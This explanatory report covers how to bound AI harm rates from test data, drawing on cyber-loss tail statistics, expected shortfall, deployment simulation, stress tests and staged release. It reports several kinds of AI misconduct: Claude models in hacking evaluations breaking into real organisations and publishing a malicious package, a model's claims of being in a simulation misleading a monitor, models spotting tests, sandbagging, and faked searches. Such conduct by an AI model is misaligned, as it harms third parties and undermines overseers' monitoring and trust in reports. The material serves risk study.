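Cyber losses are the closest substitute for data on AI harm, because computer attacks and faults also spread through shared software. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied the number of people whose personal data were lost in each breach and estimated a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. With that exponent, ten times as many breaches would expose about 27 times as many identities. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found exponents below 1 across business sectors, using financial losses from 2008 to 2020.

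Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and found more than 150 events with losses below $1 billion and four with losses above $1 billion. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. Extrapolating from this pattern, they expect an event that costs $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years. They call this catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance.

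That estimate extrapolates five years of data to an event 100 times as large as any in them. It also measures size by the number of victims who filed claims, which the researchers assume tracks economic loss. Other researchers have fitted lognormal distributions, which are also heavy-tailed but have a finite mean and variance, to breach sizes, according to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021). The cyber data are therefore good evidence that losses have heavy tails, but weaker evidence that their mean is infinite.

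AI losses may follow the same pattern, but this is conjecture. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, uses public data on losses in neighbouring fields only to check that its range of severities is plausible, not to estimate how often agents will cause claims.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, and colleagues forecast that losses "could become heavy-tailed" because the AI market is so concentrated. According to market data, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could reach thousands of businesses at once. If a faulty update makes 1,000 agents lose $1,000 each, an insurer in effect faces a single loss of $1 million.

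They also point to growing harm from single incidents. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, saying they had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths have followed. But the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of severity stays the same. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, the largest of 1,000 is typically about eight times the largest of 100. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, so the largest loss was likely to grow somewhat even without a change in severity. They also estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

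*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a toy model in which an AI system stays safe until a fluctuating quantity crosses a threshold, then jumps to a harmful state. If damage grows without limit close to the threshold, losses can have a Pareto-like tail. For example, suppose damage is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance past the threshold, and all small distances are equally likely. The chance that damage exceeds y is then proportional to 1/y, so the tail exponent is 1. The model contains no data, and in this version damage is oddly worst just past the threshold. If damage instead increases with distance, the tail is heavy only if the fluctuations can be large enough.

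### Limits on the largest loss

One objection is that real losses have an upper limit. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. The mean must therefore be finite, whatever exponent we estimate from the data.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, agree that the mean is finite, but show that it depends on a maximum loss that the data don't reveal. Suppose losses start at $1,000 and have a tail exponent of 0.8 up to a maximum, with any larger loss counted as the maximum. The mean is about $75,000 if the maximum is $1 billion and about $311,000 if it is $1 trillion. Only about 1 incident in 63,000 reaches $1 billion, so a record of several thousand incidents would probably look the same in both cases.

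Their method combines the data with a limit known from elsewhere. They first convert each loss Y, between a minimum L and a maximum H, into

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This conversion hardly changes ordinary losses but greatly increases those near the maximum. If the minimum loss is negligible and the maximum is $1 billion, a loss of $1 million becomes $1.0005 million, while one of $900 million becomes $2.3 billion. The converted losses have no upper limit, so standard methods for heavy tails apply to them. Converting the fitted tail back gives a finite average, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean because the data don't show it directly.

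Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They used the world's population as the maximum death toll and fitted the tail to the roughly 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The shadow mean for these large epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million. The estimated tail exponent was about 0.6, with a rough 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.7, so the data don't settle whether the mean would be infinite without the population limit. AI developers don't yet have a comparable list of large losses.

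Another objection is that people can limit losses deliberately. A control on what an agent may do can be very effective. If the developer's agent has a tail exponent of 1.1 and a control prevents anyone from losing more than $10,000 in one event, the mean loss drops from $11,000 to about $3,100. But the control has to work in the events that would otherwise cost the most. If it fails at random in a tenth of events, the mean is still only about $3,900. If it fails in just the 8 percent of events that would have cost more than $10,000, the mean stays at $11,000.

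The developer therefore needs tests in which the agent fails and the control has to respond. In Srivastava's made-up example, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 tests without a control and in 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate falls by a factor of 24, but after allowing for chance, the results show only that the control cuts the rate to at most 41 percent of the original. A limit per agent can also still allow a large loss across the fleet, since 1,000 agents with a shared fault could lose $10,000 each, or $10 million in total.

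Insurance limits are different because they cap what the insurer pays, not the harm. Henderson and colleagues ranked events by number of victims partly because policy limits hide the full size of large losses. The limits also don't always protect the insurance industry. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, so its possible loss grows with each contract.

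Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for costlier ones. Insurers can also exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the model. Governments, businesses and victims would then bear most of the largest losses.

### How much data a tail estimate needs

Extreme-value methods can estimate a tail without describing every small loss. The analyst chooses a high threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above it:

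P(loss − u > w, given that loss > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here, σ sets the scale and ξ, which equals 1/α, sets how heavy the tail is. The theory behind the formula applies to many distributions if the threshold is high enough, but a higher threshold leaves fewer losses to fit.

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, applied a related method to a database of real cyber complaints made to the Gendarmerie Nationale, a French police force. AI developers would need a similar database, with a loss recorded for each incident.

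With k losses in a Pareto tail, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about α/√k, so the estimate becomes more precise as large losses accumulate. If 100 losses give an estimate of 1.1, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. An exponent of 1.32 implies a mean of about four times the minimum loss, while an exponent of 0.88 implies an infinite mean. If the estimate stayed at 1.1, ruling out an exponent of 1 would take about 465 losses. At one incident in 10,000 episodes, the developer would need about 4.6 million episodes to collect that many, even if every incident belonged to the tail and the sandbox recorded its full loss.

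Data on real losses would avoid the sandbox problem, but AI systems change while the data accumulate. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so a model of past losses may always describe earlier systems. More data wouldn't solve this if the newest agents can cause kinds of damage that older ones couldn't.

### Expected shortfall

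The mean also gives little information about how bad the worst cases are. A common alternative is expected shortfall, the average of the losses at or above a chosen percentile (the value at risk). The table compares the developer's Pareto losses with losses from an exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

| Distribution of losses | Mean | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
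| Exponential | $11,000 | $51,000 | $62,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | $11,000 | $66,000 | $724,000 |

The means are the same and the 99th percentiles are close, but the expected shortfalls differ by a factor of about 12. Expected shortfall reflects a danger that the other two measures don't, but it depends heavily on the part of the distribution with the least data. In a sample of 100 losses, the worst 1 percent is a single loss. If the 99th percentile is $66,000, the expected shortfall is about $285,000 with an exponent of 1.3 and about $1.4 million with an exponent of 1.05. A sample of 100 losses is too small to distinguish between these exponents.

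Srivastava would therefore allow a tail figure only if a defensible distribution of losses supports it. Otherwise, evaluators should report upper bounds where they can, along with the loss in a severe but plausible scenario and the assumptions behind it. The scenario needs no probability, because it is used to test whether the organisation could withstand the loss. For the developer, the scenario might be that all 1,000 agents receive the same faulty update overnight and nobody notices until morning. The framework is new, and Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

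Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, agree that past losses can't describe frontier AI risk, partly because nobody has yet thought of some kinds of catastrophe. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. But they still want probabilities, so they propose that one team would write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Their model is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

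The two proposals differ on whether expert judgement can stand in for missing data. Trout and colleagues report that insurers priced nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little accident data, which gives some support to the view that it can. But a nuclear plant has a fixed design and known ways to fail, while a general-purpose agent's uses keep changing. An underwriter's estimate might still help a company decide how much money to hold in reserve, but quoting it as a measured expected shortfall would hide that it came from judgement.

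### Training agents to fail predictably

Developers might change the agent so that existing forecasting methods work, instead of looking for a better method. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) started from Anthropic's method of extending a straight line through the highest risk scores in a test. They first showed that it can fail on real conversations. They took messages that a dataset had marked as toxic and scored how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models.

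Some of the error is chance, but the rest depends on the tail of the model's score distribution, including any rare, risky kind of task that the test missed. If a model's behaviour on common tasks provides no information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare behaviour from a test that lacks those tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself to reduce the forecast error. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce that error.

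A model could also become predictable by becoming reliably dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful response on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise a risk score.

The main language-model experiment was a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Each test had 44 prompts and usually included none of the rare, specially optimised attacks, while each deployment had 891 prompts and usually included at least one. On new passwords, the new training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast cut it by a factor of less than 6, whether used separately or together. The new method also made the worst leak about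 40 orders of magnitude less likely, about the same reduction as ordinary safety training achieved.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent to do the task well reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a statistical correction to each raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2.

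The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score misses, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

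None of these scores measured financial loss. The password score was the probability of one failure, and the grid score measured how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. A developer could in principle use the logarithm of the money lost as the score, since the logarithm of a Pareto loss has exactly the straight-line tail that the forecast assumes. Training would then need a realistic financial loss for every simulated task, including the consequences that a sandbox normally prevents.

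## Failures that depend on conditions the tests did not contain

An agent that is harmless in every tested situation may still be dangerous in one that its testers left out. A condition is any feature of a situation that might change the harm rate, such as a live internet connection or a month of saved notes. If no test episode includes a particular condition, running more of the same tests won't show how the agent behaves under it.

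### The harm rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a developer divides real use into conditions that don't overlap. If w_c is the share of real use under condition c and p_c is the harm rate under that condition, then

deployment harm rate = Σ w_c × p_c,

where Σ means adding up over all the conditions. The harm rate in the tests is Σ v_c × p_c, where v_c is the share of test episodes under condition c. When v_c is zero, p_c drops out of the test rate altogether. The upper bound on p_c is then 100 percent, whatever the sample size.

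For example, suppose a developer ran 29,956 episodes without internet access and found no harm, enough for an upper bound of 0.01 percent on the harm rate under those conditions. If 1 percent of real use involves a live connection, the harm rate in that untested use could be as high as 100 percent. The upper bound on the overall deployment harm rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the untested use.

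| Share of real use untested | Total bound after 29,956 clean tests | Total bound after 299,572 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.011% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.101% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1.001% |
| 10% | 10.01% | 10.001% |

With 1 percent of use untested, about 270,000 extra tests without internet access lower the total bound by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Running 299 clean tests with a live connection would lower it to about 0.02 percent, because they would cut the bound on p_c from 100 percent to 1 percent. (To have 95 percent confidence in both bounds at once, the developer would need about a quarter more tests of each kind.)

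Nobody expects an agent to cause harm every time it goes online, so 100 percent is a worst case. If an engineer could justify a limit of 10 percent, the total bound would be 0.11 percent. But the offline tests can't justify that limit, so the engineer would need other grounds for it.

### The impossibility argument

The general argument has four premises:

1. The deployment harm rate is the average of the harm rates under each condition, weighted by how common each condition is in use.
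2. Some real use takes place under a condition that no test contained.
3. A test provides direct evidence only about the conditions it contained.
4. Nothing else that the developer knows limits the harm rate under the missing condition.

No number of tests can lower the upper bound on the deployment harm rate below the missing condition's share of use. Two agents could behave identically under every tested condition but differ under the missing one, where the first never causes harm and the second always does. Both are equally likely to produce any given test record, so the record can't be used to tell them apart.

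A general-purpose agent will almost certainly meet conditions its testers left out. How much this matters depends on how often those conditions occur. If a missing condition makes up one-millionth of use, it adds at most one in a million to the harm rate, which may be tolerable for small harms.

The weakest premise of the impossibility argument is that the developer knows nothing else. People often use familiar situations to judge new ones. A driver with a clean record in ten cities will probably drive safely in an eleventh, but only because the cities are alike in the ways that affect safe driving. Anyone who rejects the argument needs a similar reason to expect results from the tested conditions to hold in the untested ones. Two assumptions would provide one.

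Test results can bound the deployment harm rate if there is a known limit on how much more common any condition is in use than in the tests. Let w_c be condition c's share of use and v_c its share of the tests. If no condition is more than R times as common in use, then w_c is at most R × v_c for every condition, and the deployment harm rate is at most R times the test rate. If R is 10, the 0.3 percent bound from the developer's 1,000 clean half-hour episodes would become a deployment bound of 3 percent. A condition that appears in use but never in the tests makes R infinite.

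The developer could look for such gaps by sampling real sessions and checking whether the tests covered each one. If the tests covered all of 2,995 randomly chosen sessions, probably no more than 0.1 percent of use falls outside the tested conditions. This check can work before any harm has occurred, but it depends on knowing which features of a session matter, because a session can look covered when it differs from the tests in a way nobody thought to record.

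The other assumption is that the harm rate varies smoothly. Suppose each extra day of saved notes can raise the agent's harm rate per half-hour by at most 0.05 percentage points. The upper bound would be 0.6 percent for an agent with six days of notes, compared with 0.3 percent for a fresh agent. But small changes can have large effects on language models, as Angell and colleagues found when they had requests reworded.

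### Conditions that arise only in use

Starting each test episode fresh makes the episodes independent, but it also removes whatever an agent would have accumulated in use. Over several weeks, an agent might save thousands of notes while its users grant it access to email, then payroll, then the customer database. Twenty permissions that can each be on or off allow about a million combinations, and 1,000 episodes can cover at most a tenth of a percent of them. The agent presumably behaves similarly under most combinations, but that is an assumption about smoothness. Testers can give an agent a prepared memory, but they have to guess what a month of work would have put in it. Even a brief task may be riskier when the agent has a month of notes, so this problem is separate from whether the hazard rises beyond the length of an episode.

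Single-agent tests also leave out the presence of other agents. The message board in the Hugging Face attack existed only because many agents were running at once. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other websites. As agents write more of what is online, even an agent working alone will read more text by other agents.

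Users change too, and some build better tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original result was accurate for the testers' software but greatly understated what the model could do with better software.

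They also argue that testers can't look for a danger they haven't imagined. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that no human would. The tests would include no cases of such a danger, and the developer wouldn't know how common those cases were in use.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic found that a configuration error had given internet access to some of its tests that it believed were offline. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

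In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) followed in September. The first search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It found no other cases as severe.

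These figures give very different rates, depending on the choice of numerator and denominator.

| Events counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs with a break-in | 141,006 test runs in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts flagged for a closer look in the wider search | 1 in 2.3 million |
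| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, although the models' behaviour is the same in every row. Most of the difference comes from including transcripts in which such a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The rate that matters most for prevention would be the share of runs with a break-in among those where a model had a live connection and couldn't complete its task as intended. The table doesn't include this rate, and Anthropic hasn't published the number of such runs.

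None of the rates applies to ordinary use, because the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in normal use because users don't normally ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The developer's half-hour episodes, which stop after 50 actions, would probably have missed these incidents even with the connection open. The runs that produced them took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company.

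Anthropic also replayed parts of that run with small changes, and the results are evidence about the smoothness assumption. Without changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (67 percent). A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and a stronger instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A tester who didn't know how much authorisation mattered could easily have varied only the realism of the target and concluded that the model's behaviour was stable.

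### When a model recognises a test

Being tested is itself a condition, and it is present in almost every episode of most tests. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each, even if every task in the tests also occurs in real use.

To measure how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked it to classify each one. They also had monitoring models read the reasoning that the tested model wrote before answering and note whether it said it was in a test and whether it considered how somebody would check or score its work.

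| Source of the transcripts | Detector's answer was "test" | Model wrote that it was in a test | Model reasoned about checking or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes) | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
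| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29% |

In each traditional test, the detector labeled between 98.9 and 100 percent of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

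Suppose that 99 percent of the developer's 1,000 episodes look like tests to the agent, while 95 percent of real sessions look real. Only about 10 of the episodes then look real, and if all 10 are harmless, the upper bound on the harm rate in real-looking sessions is 26 percent. If the agent's behaviour might depend entirely on whether a session looks real, the upper bound on its harm rate in deployment is about 25 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent that 1,000 harmless episodes would otherwise give.

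That is a worst case, because the detector had the whole transcript and was asked directly whether it was a test, whereas a model working on a task may never consider the question. In the coding tasks, the detector recognised every test, but GPT-5.2 never wrote that it was in one. A model may still recognise a test without writing that it has. The detector's figures also don't show whether GPT-5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test.

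The usual concern is that a dangerous model would behave well during tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that it might deliberately do badly on a test of hacking ability, so that the developer installs weaker security. Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic built simulated versions of the failed exercises, and whenever a model took a severely harmful action in them, it had written that the environment or the people in it were fake. Recognisable tests could therefore overstate the harm that such a model does in real use, provided it doesn't mistake real use for a test.

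Claude Mythos 5 apparently made that mistake on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but by September it regretted basing such a strong claim on the model's own statements. In replays, Mythos 5 mostly continued even when Anthropic made a simulation look less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Its stated belief may have been partly an excuse to finish the task. If so, more realistic tests would change its behaviour less than its reasoning suggests.

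### Simulating deployment

The most direct reply to the impossibility argument is to take the test conditions from real use. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They choose user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after each chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use grading models with fixed instructions to detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit to find new ones. After the release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with their forecasts.

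Nobody has to list the conditions in advance, because the sample contains them in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. R is close to 1 for the period sampled. The simulated conversations also look real, since GPT-5.2's detector labelled 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having finished a task. Across three of the releases, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates the researchers later measured. Forecasts this accurate would be very useful to a developer who otherwise had only a set of adversarial prompts and did not know how often users sent similar ones.

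The simulation was also better than OpenAI's existing tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult prompts from past conversations. When the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the existing tests.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. A developer who wants warning of a new problem would care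 more about the 11 large changes, though the simulation's worst error was on one of them.

That error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The previous model did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about 3.

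Although the test conversations were representative, the simulation ran on a different computing setup from the one that served real users, and this difference seems to have been the cause. By replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to it, the researchers could measure the error from the setup separately from the error caused by changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

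For ordinary chat, then, the mix of conversations may matter less than the impossibility argument's worst case suggests. In a further experiment, the researchers ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Conversations around two years old still gave useful forecasts. However, these were common misbehaviours, and the result doesn't show that rates of rare harm are as stable.

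The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding agent and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. Harms specific to those uses had no weight in the forecasts. The main experiments also produced only one reply per conversation, so they couldn't show how a user's response to that reply might lead to trouble later. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

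Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal coding sessions, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool use and read-only versions of network services. A judge saw the real and simulated endings of a session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. This is encouraging, though a simulation can be convincing and still produce the wrong rate of harm.

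Sample size still limits the detection of rare harms, since even 1 million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Importance sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest, might help if past conversations can produce the failure at all. They add that it wouldn't be enough for dangers that come with a new ability and that old conversations don't trigger. For example, if an agent is the first that can work unsupervised for a week, there are no records of earlier agents doing so to replay.

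### Stress tests

Testers who can't sample a condition may be able to create it. A stress test deliberately puts a system in a difficult situation, such as a task it can complete only by breaking a rule. Before July, Anthropic's tests had never included the situation behind its incidents, which was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real.

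Its simulated version consisted of 150 runs of such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of its runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Severe harm included breaking into another organisation's system and deceiving a person.

A stress test estimates p_c in the weighted sum, but not w_c, how common the condition is in use. If an agent like Mythos 5 met this situation in 1 session in 1,000, harm would occur in about 1 session in 1,200. If it met the situation once in a million sessions, harm would occur in about 1 in 1.2 million. Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations occur in use. It also warns that the 82 percent may be too high, because the AI system running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

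Stress tests are best at showing that a failure can happen. One clear case is enough, and the developer can start work on a fix without knowing how often the failure happens. Repeated runs can show that a single case was misleading. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, and Anthropic initially treated this as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5 percent of the time.

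Clean results are harder to interpret than failures. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a tempting opportunity to misbehave can expose a bad model but can never provide robust evidence that a model is good, since a sophisticated model might recognise the test. A stress test can still provide far more evidence per run than ordinary prompts if bad models fail it much more often than good ones. In Kaur's example, a procedure draws out harm from a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time, so one clean run divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials to do the same if they drew out harm from the dangerous model 1 time in 1,000 and from the acceptable one 1 time in 2,000.

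To find out whether a stress test can detect a dangerous model, testers need to try it on a model they know is bad. Anthropic had one for its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit scoring systems did so in 38 percent of runs. If that version is typical of dangerous models and safe models never attack, ten runs without an attack reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 120. This holds only for this kind of danger, and only if the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the simulation.

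### Staged release

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. Each stage samples real conditions, including new abilities and live networks, without anyone having to imagine them beforehand. Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model served as a first stage of this kind and exposed failures that its tests had missed.

Each expansion may add more exposure than all the earlier stages combined. If a clean record covers exposure T and the next stage adds nine times as much, the 3X/T rule gives an upper bound of 27 harmful events for that stage. The bound stays at or below 3 only if no stage adds more exposure than the total so far. Growing from 1,000 episodes to a billion would then take about 20 stages. If the bound must be 0.1 because each event would be very severe, a stage can add only a thirtieth of the total so far. The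 same growth would then take about 420 stages, or eight years at one stage a week.

A stage with no reported harm may still have caused harm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. If people notice only one harmful event in ten, the upper bound on the rate of harm after a clean stage is ten times as high as it appears.

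The first users may also differ from later ones, because developers often begin with employees or trusted partners, who are unlikely to include many attackers. A first stage with ten agents can't include a message board with hundreds of participants. No copy will have six months of accumulated notes and permissions until it has been running for six months, even if the developer releases many copies on the first day.
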